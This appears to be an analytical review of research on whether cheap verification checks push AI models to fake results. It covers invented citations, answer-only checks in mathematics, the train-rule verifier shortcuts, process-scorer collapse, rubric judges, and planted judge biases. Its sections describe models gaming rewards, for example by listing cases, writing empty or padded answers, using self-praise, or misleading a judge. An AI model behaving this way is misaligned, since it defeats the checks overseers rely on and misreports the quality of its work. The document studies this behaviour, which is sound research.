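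The list therefore gives little sign that one error has replaced the other. Thirty of the 50 decisions concerned people representing themselves, who may not check anything, but the results for lawyers were similar. Invented material appeared in 26 of those 30 decisions and in 16 of the 20 involving lawyers.

The list is also weak evidence on this question, since it contains only what a court noticed and wrote about. An opponent can expose an invented case in a minute, while a slanted description of a real one might pass as ordinary advocacy. More attention from judges would add entries even if filings stayed the same. The tools have also changed. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that newer models cite more cases per document, including less familiar ones that take longer to verify. A shift towards misdescribed cases could come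 from models that find real cases by searching legal databases, even if no lawyer checks the citations.

### What the new rules check

Research publishing has had less time to adjust. In May 2026 arXiv, where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, clarified its penalties for unchecked AI output. Under the rule, as FlowingData (2026) reproduces it, authors are responsible for every error, including incorrect references. But arXiv penalizes them only when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what the model wrote, and the rule's examples of such evidence are invented references and stray comments from the model. Offenders may not submit for a year, and after that arXiv accepts their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them.

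Requiring incontrovertible evidence protects authors who make honest mistakes, but it also means that the penalty depends mostly on whether references exist. A real paper cited for something it doesn't say rarely meets that standard, because a tired human could have made the same error. An author who fears a ban may check only that each cited paper exists. This may take very little work, because in a study of biomedical papers described by Fortune (2026), most of those with invented references had only one or two.

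Courts can ask for more. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a 2026 change to one state's court rules requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". "Accurately cited" could cover what a case says, or only its name and page number. Neither this rule nor arXiv's has been in force long enough to show whether misdescription has increased. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) also reports doubts that anyone can enforce arXiv's rule at scale. Reading the sources behind a random sample of citations would be a manageable additional check.

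### Rewarding citations during training

Developers already reward models for their citations, so an experiment could settle what the court records can't. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains a model to write research reports, uses a reward that is a weighted sum of two scores: the proportion of cited identifiers that match a stored source, and how well the sources support the claims. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar sum, with a weight of 0.6 on support and 0.4 on the structure of the citations. A report with perfect structure and no support would earn 0.4, and raising support to half its maximum would bring the total to 0.7. Because the model still gains from real support, training with this kind of reward can't show what would happen if the reward depended only on whether the cited sources exist.

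Other designs try to block particular ways of faking citations. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) rewards a model when the citations in its text match its reference list, but penalises it for more than 3.5 citations per source. *ATTRICITE* (2026) gives a model a passage with the citation removed and rewards it for finding the paper that the author cited. It leaves the passage's own paper out of the search results so the model can't copy the answer from that paper's bibliography. Earning this reward takes more than citing a paper that exists, but where the author cited the wrong paper, the model must repeat the mistake.

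*Proof-of-Use* (2025) tests whether the model depends on its evidence. The training procedure corrupts the cited text and rewards the model for becoming less confident that the text is helpful. If the model had added the citation only for show, the corruption should not change its confidence. However, the model might learn to recognise corrupted text without using the intact version any better.

Researchers would need a three-way comparison, like the one for readability, to find out whether existence checks cause misattribution. One copy of a model would get no reward for citations, a second would get a reward for citing sources that exist, and a third would get a reward for citing sources that support its claims. There would be displacement if the second copy's citations supported its claims less often than the first copy's did.

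Without that comparison, displacement has not been shown for citations. Difficulty and neglect could account for the whole gap between the share of links that work and the share of claims that are supported. An easier first test would be to repeat Rao and colleagues' experiment with and without the link checker, and have a judge read the cited pages to see whether they support the claims.

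## Does a correct final answer mean a sound derivation?

Researchers have come closer in mathematics and logic than with citations to training the same model with and without a stricter check. The easy check compares the final answer with a key and leaves out the derivation, the steps that are supposed to justify the answer. A computer can do this almost instantly, but following a derivation takes someone who knows the subject.

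### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems in two ways. One version wrote many solutions to each problem, and training reinforced any whose answer matched the key. The other learned to imitate people's step-by-step solutions. The two versions gave wrong answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time.

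Human raters then looked for faulty steps in solutions with correct answers. They found at least one in 19.8% of the solutions from the version trained on answers and in 11.4% of those from the version trained on human solutions. These rates are rough because the raters often disagreed. The rates were 7.9% and 4.8% when counting only solutions that both raters faulted, and 31.7% and 18.0% when counting solutions that at least one rater faulted.

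In one faulty solution, the model has to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly calculates 6 masks a day, then writes that there are "2 days in a day" and doubles the 6 to get the correct answer, 12.

The extra faults look like neglect, since the same network learned better steps when it had human examples to imitate. A better test for displacement is the version that Uesato and colleagues trained on human solutions and then rewarded for correct answers. Its wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while its rate of faulty steps went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a rise that could easily be chance. Adding the answer check therefore did little or no damage to the reasoning.

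Uesato and colleagues also trained a model to predict, after each step, whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched its training target, the correctness of the final answer, only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. When they used this predictor as the reward in place of the answer key, the rate of faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though no human had graded steps to train it.

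They warn that mathematics is a favourable case, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other areas, unwanted behaviour can improve the measured result. For instance, an assistant might raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

Harder problems give a model more incentive to skip the derivation. In the study that supplied the earlier example with the functions f and g, Mang and colleagues rewarded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model only for correct answers and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems, including olympiad questions. Four annotators sorted the responses that had correct answers but flawed reasoning into six types.

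| Flaw | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped condition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming the result for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | The correct expression appears with no derivation | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
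| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These flaws differ in seriousness. A teacher might take off one mark for a skipped condition, but a miracle step leaves out the part the problem was meant to test.

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely attempts. The correct answer was among the 64 for 83% of the problems on which the model had produced a miracle step, and for 63% of those on which its solution had other flaws. The model may have memorised some answers from its original training data and jumped to them when its derivation failed. But this is only a correlation, and some of the answers may have been easier to guess.

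Larger models made the same mistakes, though less often. Mang and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on 32 questions and found flawed reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The rates on ordinary questions are probably lower, because they had picked questions on which every correct answer from their small model came from flawed reasoning.

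They then trained another copy of the small model with a reward for its reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, and a separate 4-billion-parameter model used the rubric to score the whole solution from 0 to 10. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and skipped conditions from 232 to 113. On the 2024 AIME contest, the share of problems that the model solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The share with a correct answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound, also rose, from about 58% to 84%.

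This is good evidence of neglect, because the model reasoned better once training rewarded good reasoning. Mang and colleagues had no copy that went through the same training without the answer check, so the result is not evidence of displacement. The final judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wasn't fully independent, because it had also written the rubrics and scored the examples that trained the reward model. However, its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts, and it showed no sign of favouring the copy trained on rubrics.

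One kind of flaw, harmless errors, increased from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this to longer solutions, which leave more room for mistakes. Of the solutions to which the reward model gave full marks, 17.6% were flawed, so a model trained against it for longer might have learned to exploit its grading errors.

### Rules for trains, and lists of trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that an incomplete check can cause faking. In each puzzle, a model is given descriptions of some trains and their cars, told which trains go east and which go west, and asked for a general rule that explains the difference. For example, suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. One good rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model could instead write "train0 goes east, train1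 goes west", which doesn't explain the difference or predict which way a third train would go.

The ordinary verifier applies the model's output to the trains in the puzzle and checks that each gets the right direction, so both the rule and the list pass. Comparing the output with a reference answer wouldn't solve the problem, because there are many ways to write the same rule.

Helff and colleagues therefore rename the trains and cars, for example changing train0 and train1 to t1 and t2, but leave the colours and other features alone. They then run the same output on the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it uses the old train names. Any output that passes before the renaming and fails afterwards counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's final output, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

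It also catches answers that look like rules but only list cases. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has one particular car, or another, and so on through a series of named cars. This only identifies the eastbound trains by naming their cars.

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. Models trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. GPT-5 produced 4, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano produced 368. GPT-5-mini produced 0, 32 and 84 at low, medium and high reasoning effort (the results table gives 83 for high effort).

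The division between the two groups isn't perfect. Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo-3's developers, who publish their methods, used RLVR to train both the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, and neither produced a shortcut. OLMo-3.1, which was trained with more RLVR, produced 13 shortcuts. Training with verifiable rewards therefore doesn't always lead to shortcuts, and may do so only after it has continued for some time.

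Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use extra computation to find shortcuts instead of reasoning better. In their results for the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5-mini did both.

| Reasoning effort | Found a real rule | Used a shortcut | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| Medium | 23% | 7% | 70% |
| High | 44% | 24% | 32% |

At high effort the model found far more real rules, but about a third of the outputs that would pass the ordinary verifier were shortcuts. Someone who saw only that verifier's results would think the model had solved 68% of the puzzles.

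Shortcuts were also more common on harder puzzles. Across all the models, 40 came from the ten easier levels and 458 from the ten harder ones. This fits the earn-or-fake model, because a list takes little effort however hard the rule is to find. The comparison between sizes fits less well. In the earn-or-fake model, faking becomes worthwhile as capability rises, yet GPT-5-nano used shortcuts on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles and GPT-5 on only one. A list takes little effort for any of these models, so extra capability may mainly make it easier to find the real rule. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o found a real rule for only 1% of the hardest puzzles and never used a shortcut.

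To test whether the verifier was responsible, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, varying only the reward. One copy earned the reward when its output gave the right directions for the original trains, and the other when its output did so for the renamed trains. The researchers recorded both scores throughout each run, so the score not used as the reward served as a held-out check.

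With the ordinary verifier, the scores on the original and renamed trains stayed together until about step 250. The score on the original trains then kept rising while the other levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed close to zero. The incomplete check caused the shortcuts, and the stricter one removed them. This is displacement in the sense that faking increased, but the ability to find real rules stopped improving rather than collapsing.

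The experiment had only one run for each verifier, with a small model and a single family of puzzles in which the fake is very easy to write. Helff and colleagues don't know whether the same would happen with larger models or in other kinds of reasoning. The renaming test can also miss some fakes. A model could describe every eastbound train by all its features ("a long red car and a short blue one, or ...") without finding what the trains have in common. Such a list would pass the renaming test, and neither score would reveal it.

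### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

In most mathematics problems, a model has no shortcut as reliable as listing the trains. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that a reward for the answer alone then improves the reasoning as well. Suppose a share p of a model's attempts at a problem have sound reasoning. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the probability that flawed reasoning does. The average reward is

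pα + (1 − p)β

GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, reinforces attempts that score above the average. Sound attempts score (1 − p)(α − β) above the average, and flawed ones score p(α − β) below it. With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the average is 0.41, so sound attempts are 0.49 above it and flawed ones 0.21 below. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common even though nobody checks it. In economic terms, sound reasoning and correct answers are complements, because work on the reasoning makes the answer easier to get.

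All of this depends on α being larger than β. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes isn't, for example when a bias from the model's original training happens to give the right answer. The train puzzles have a similar problem, because a list always gives the right directions while an honest search for a rule often fails.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that a verifier's errors do the most harm when the model can learn to trigger them, and that the overall error rate matters less. In one arithmetic experiment they describe, a verifier that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model didn't exploit another trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

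Wen and colleagues tested their argument on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RLVR. Earlier work had found that an untrained model can catch up with a trained one if both get enough attempts at each problem, which suggested that training adds little. Wen and colleagues found the same when they counted only correct answers. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, even with 1,024 attempts, because the untrained model had reached many of its correct answers through bad reasoning.

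The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on a third set that included a lot of physics. Another language model, with only 8 billion parameters, judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had it assess each solution several times and checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but the judge could still have favoured the trained model's style.

They also repeated the training and examined the model as it progressed. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the start. After 180 steps, the model was getting nearly all the easier training questions right, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still had flaws. These flaws may have persisted because α − β is close to zero when flawed reasoning reaches the right answer almost as often as sound reasoning, so the reward barely distinguishes the two. Checking answers is therefore most effective at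 improving reasoning on problems where flawed reasoning rarely reaches the right answer.

### What happens when a model scores the steps

An evaluator could check the steps directly. Training produces far too many for people to grade, so developers use process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. These scores can also help when every attempt at a problem fails, because GRPO learns by comparing rewards across attempts and learns nothing when they are all the same. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one training set.

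Agrawal and colleagues first tried using the product of the step scores as the whole reward. A model trained this way got 31% of grade-school problems right, compared with 71% for a copy trained on answers. The difference was much smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, which got 92.0% with step scores and 92.3% with answers.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a smaller model on AIME problems with step scores as its only reward, and found two ways this can fail. Their first scorer, from the Skywork series, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed. Its scores rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 during training, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. The model had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions that received high scores.

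To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's average was 0.246, so wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Nearly all the answers were still wrong, so the gain that remained after rewording doesn't show that the reasoning was good.

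The second scorer, from Qwen, looks for the first wrong step, and a solution's score is that of its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the model was getting full marks but no correct answers. It had stopped doing mathematics and wrote only an opening line promising to solve the problem step by step. The scorer correctly found no errors in that line, but nothing in the reward required the solution to make progress toward an answer.

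Agrawal and colleagues avoided the collapse by using step scores as the reward only when every attempt at a problem fails. When some attempts succeed and others fail, the reward comes from the answer. This method reached 72% accuracy on the grade-school problems. Adding only this condition to the multiplied scores brought accuracy back up from 31% to 71%. The model trained on multiplied scores averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in its training but only 0.03 from a scorer not used in training, while the model trained with the new method averaged 0.20 and 0.14.

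Step scores had worked well for Uesato and colleagues in 2022. Among their trained model's solutions with correct final answers, only 3.8% had faulty steps. Their problems were easier and their model was much larger. They also trained for at most five rounds and chose the best round by its final answers, so the model had less chance to learn the scorer's weaknesses. Checking steps can improve reasoning, but if a fallible step check replaces the answer check, the model can learn to game the step check instead.

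### What a formal proof leaves open

A proof checker removes the need for a fallible judge of the steps. In a language such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks whether every step follows from the rules. It rejects an invalid argument, however persuasive. At practically any level of AI capability, faking the derivation itself is therefore no easier than producing a valid one.

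The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem in the code is the one people wanted proved. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and reported 4,833 possible faults. They confirmed 398 mechanically, for example by finding a counterexample to a supposed theorem. Some faults raised AI systems' scores, while others lowered them because a system can't prove a statement that a translation error has made false.

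Two invented cases show how a valid proof can establish the wrong thing. If a theorem starts by assuming a triangle with sides of 1, 2 and 4, which can't exist, any conclusion follows and the proof is trivial. A translation into formal language can also drop the hard part of a problem. The earlier problem about f and g was to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. A formal version might require only a proof that f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 satisfy it, which takes a few lines. The model's miracle step would then do no harm, because the proof would no longer have to show where the pair came from or whether there are others.

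The danger is greater when the system that writes the proof also writes the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi describe a method in which software translates a model's answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. About 15 in every 100 answers the method accepted were wrong (a precision of 84.5%). A person can guard against this by reading the statement and its definitions, which takes expertise but is usually much less work than reading the proof.

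A valid proof of the right theorem can pass a proof assistant's kernel without anyone having followed the argument, so it may not improve anyone's understanding. If understanding is the real goal of mathematics, solving a problem is only a proxy for it.

The reasoning of Wen and colleagues helps explain why this stand-in used to work. When people had to find proofs themselves, those who understood a problem were far more likely to prove the theorem than those who didn't, so rewarding proofs also rewarded understanding. AI narrows that difference by letting people obtain proofs they couldn't have found on their own.

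A conference or journal could respond by asking authors to explain their work in a video. That would help check whether the authors understand it, which a proof checker can't do, but it would be easier to fake. An author could fluently read out a script written by a model without being able to say why a particular assumption matters. Live questions would be harder to prepare for but would take far more of the reviewers' time.

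## Does a more accurate checker help if the criteria are incomplete?

Developers often rely on a rubric when there is neither an answer key nor a formal proof. A more accurate judge should make fewer mistakes in applying the criteria, but it might also push the model towards whatever the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model with a weak judge and with a strong one, so their results can show whether this happens.

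### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

The model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, trained on about 12,500 medical prompts in some runs and about 19,800 science prompts in others. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with everything else the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers but did not affect training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

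The reward is the share of the rubric's total weight that an answer earns, either by meeting desirable criteria or by avoiding faults:

R = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for stating the dose and 2 for not inventing side effects. An answer that names the drug, omits the dose and invents no side effects scores 7 out of 10. If the judge wrongly credits the dose, the same answer scores 10.

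Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate to measure how much of the model's apparent progress comes from such mistakes. Every 25 training steps, they list the criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't credit 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. If the training judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

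| Field | Judge used in training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | Between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | Between 19% and 28%, with no upward trend |

The share of new credits that are mistakes can rise only because real progress slows. If 60 new credits are genuine and 40 are mistakes, the rate is 40%. If the judge later makes 40 mistakes again but the model makes only 20 real improvements, the rate is 67%.

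But other results show that the answers did get worse under the weak judge. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters wrote better answers than the small model, but their exploitation rates rose by about as much as the small model's under the weak judge.

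Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar split with newer Qwen models and a different stronger judge. In one medical run, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. As they point out, a merely stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, but its scores would not fall while the training judge's rose.

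The rates under the strong judge are harder to interpret because the panel may sometimes have been wrong when it overruled that judge. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with medical experts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The strong judge scored 80.2, which is within the panel members' range of 79.7 to 80.9.

### The same mistakes, only fewer

A stronger judge might avoid some kinds of mistakes, and the model might then rely more on the other kinds. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which the judge wrongly gave credit by the reason for the error. In 36.0% of them, the judge passed an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer had left out or only implied. In the other 29.4%, it accepted something that was close to what the criterion required, or merely on the same topic.

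These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same under both judges, although the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits. The stronger judge made fewer mistakes of every kind, and no kind replaced another, which is evidence against displacement among them. However, models sorted the mistakes and the categories are broad, so a shift from one trick to another within a category could have gone unnoticed.

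*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a typical judging mistake. A patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

They tested how much such credits depend on what an answer contains. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of the credits, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only generic statements and kept the required content, the judges gave 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. The required content therefore made little difference. This assumes GPT-5.5 deleted everything relevant, and judges might do better on answers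 from a model that had not been trained against them.

A judge's accuracy before training can also be a poor guide to its accuracy later. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but whose rejection rate fell to 17% as the model producing the answers became stronger.

Since a panel is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper way to tell when training has stopped helping. They add the rubric to the model's instructions, collect its answers, and calculate the probability the model assigns to those answers without the rubric. The higher the probability, the more the model already writes as if it had seen the rubric. In all four runs, this measure and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, whereas the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end. But because the measure relies on the same rubric, it can't reveal what the rubric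 leaves out.

### What the rubrics left out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubrics by comparing answers to 500 medical prompts from the original model and the one trained under the strong judge. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

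The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to classify the 12,956 criteria for these prompts. Criteria that reward inclusion, such as listing at least three symptoms, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise faults, such as making up eligibility rules, carried 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading or bloated.

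Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Given the weights, the first change added about 13.4 percentage points to the average score and the second subtracted less than 0.2, so the model was penalized little for making more of these faults. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which can be a single stock sentence and rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Specific factual statements, which require knowledge, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

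The evidence for this cause is a correlation. As the model met more inclusion criteria, its answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778 and contained more false claims. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not train another model on rubrics that gave more weight to faults.

They also found a smaller decline in quality on HealthBench, and consider this consistent with its rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on faults. The comparison doesn't support that explanation, because the model was trained on the other rubrics and the judges who rated overall quality saw no rubric. The smaller decline more likely comes from the different questions.

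Factual correctness may have fallen because the trained model made more claims, with about the same accuracy per claim as before. The scale was based on the number of false claims, and the instructions told judges to mark down long lists with several errors. Meeting more inclusion criteria was associated with more false claims, but had almost no relationship with the share of claims that were false. The additional false claims could still harm a patient who acts on one of them.

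The strong judge's greater accuracy reduced the total damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one, even though the rubrics did little to discourage length. We would expect the opposite pattern if the strong judge had pushed the model into the rubrics' gaps.

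These results come from a small model with one training run per setting, and only the findings on judge errors include larger models. All the judges are also models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones, so agreement among a panel of three is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Adding penalties

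If the rubrics contain too few penalties, adding some should help. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and three runs for each reward. It measures "appropriateness" by having a model apply physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

Ordinary rubric training raised the rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. The same model reached 66.3 on appropriateness when trained to imitate example answers instead, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the low score.

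The paper attributes the problem mainly to the way the reward adds up points. Under a weighted sum, an answer that leaves out an urgent referral can make up the lost points with reminders to rest and drink water. The paper proposes putting related criteria in groups and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the referral and the two reminders have equal weight, an answer with only the reminders scores two-thirds under the weighted sum but zero when the three are grouped. The full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, a condition such as "delays urgent care" that cancels the group's credit.

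| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum of criteria, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups, no failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so missing criteria were not the only problem. Failure clauses added 2.3 points, but the runs varied enough that this could be due to chance. Shorter answers hardly helped.

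The failure clauses did change the incentive for the faults they covered. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to recommend a needless high-risk test, the ordinary reward rose by 0.3 points, while the reward with failure clauses fell by 5.8. But adding unrequested material still raised the reward, and the model trained with failure clauses wrote about three times as much as the untrained one.

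Fan and Yoon try a broader penalty. Their method, which also rewrites rubrics during training, caps the rubric reward at a score for how well the evidence supports the whole answer, so an unsupported claim can lower the reward even if no criterion mentions it. An answer also earns credit on each criterion only to the extent that it contains the required content and supports it. Removing these checks lowered results by 1.22 points on difficult HealthBench questions and by 2.59 on questions about dental X-rays. They ran each version only once, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

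Judges without a rubric can also disagree widely. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared answers from an untrained model and one trained on the sum, without seeing any criteria. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, one preferred it in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. Mahmoud and colleagues' three judges did agree that the medical answers had got worse.

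### Which weaknesses a model finds

A real judge has many unknown biases, so it is hard to tell which of them a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting biases themselves. They added a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. For each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks, following instructions and giving medical advice.

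The model never exploited the bias in two of the eight runs, one rewarding blessings in instruction following and the other rewarding the special format in medical advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features are so rare in those tasks that the model would have needed much longer to discover the bonus. The table shows the other six runs.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
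|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in poor answers. Exploitation generally began sooner when the feature was not associated with poor answers. This may be because training reinforces whatever accompanies good answers, so the model produces the feature more often and finds the bonus sooner. With six cases, the pattern is only suggestive.

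Once exploitation began, it spread quickly in every run except the one that rewarded the format. The untrained model produced that format only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. This fits the idea of a faking threshold, since a model gains little from a trick it can't yet perform reliably.

Wang and colleagues also trained a copy on each task without the bonus, which shows the effect of the planted flaw. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, the copy trained without the bonus scored 47.4, and the model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1. The other two medical biases did less harm, leaving the model slightly above its starting point. This fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion about errors that a model can learn to trigger. Even if a model exploits nothing in a short run, as happened in two cases, the judge may still have weaknesses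 that longer training would expose.

### Judges that reason before they score

One way to improve a judge is to let it reason before it gives a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as a reference judge and trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce its scores. Some of the Qwen judges scored immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then used the Qwen judges to train chatbots and had the reference judge rate the results.

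Judges that scored immediately led to reward hacking at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The chatbots' scores from the training judge approached the maximum, while their ratings from the reference judge eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving the largest judge rubrics written by the reference judge raised its agreement with the reference from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but did not prevent the hacking.

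With reasoning judges, the reference judge's ratings also rose. But when Liu and colleagues read the output of one highly rated chatbot, they found that it had learned to mislead the judge about the quality of its answers instead of helping the user. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a separate benchmark, which preferred the chatbot's answers to a baseline model's about 90% of the time on creative writing. Adding a warning about the trick to the reference judge's instructions did not help.

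A judge's agreement with the reference judge poorly predicted the results of training with it. A 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning scored 85.9 on agreement, and chatbots trained with it earned high ratings from the reference judge. A similar judge that had never seen that reasoning scored 85.1, but chatbots trained with it showed the usual hacking and earned high scores only from the judge that trained them.

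These answers fooled GPT-OSS-120B, the reference judge, which is also the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. In Liu and colleagues' runs, its ratings began to climb steeply only after about 700 to 1,000 steps, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model for about 475. The step counts are not directly comparable because the training set-ups differ, but the low exploitation rates under the strong judge might not have lasted through a longer run.

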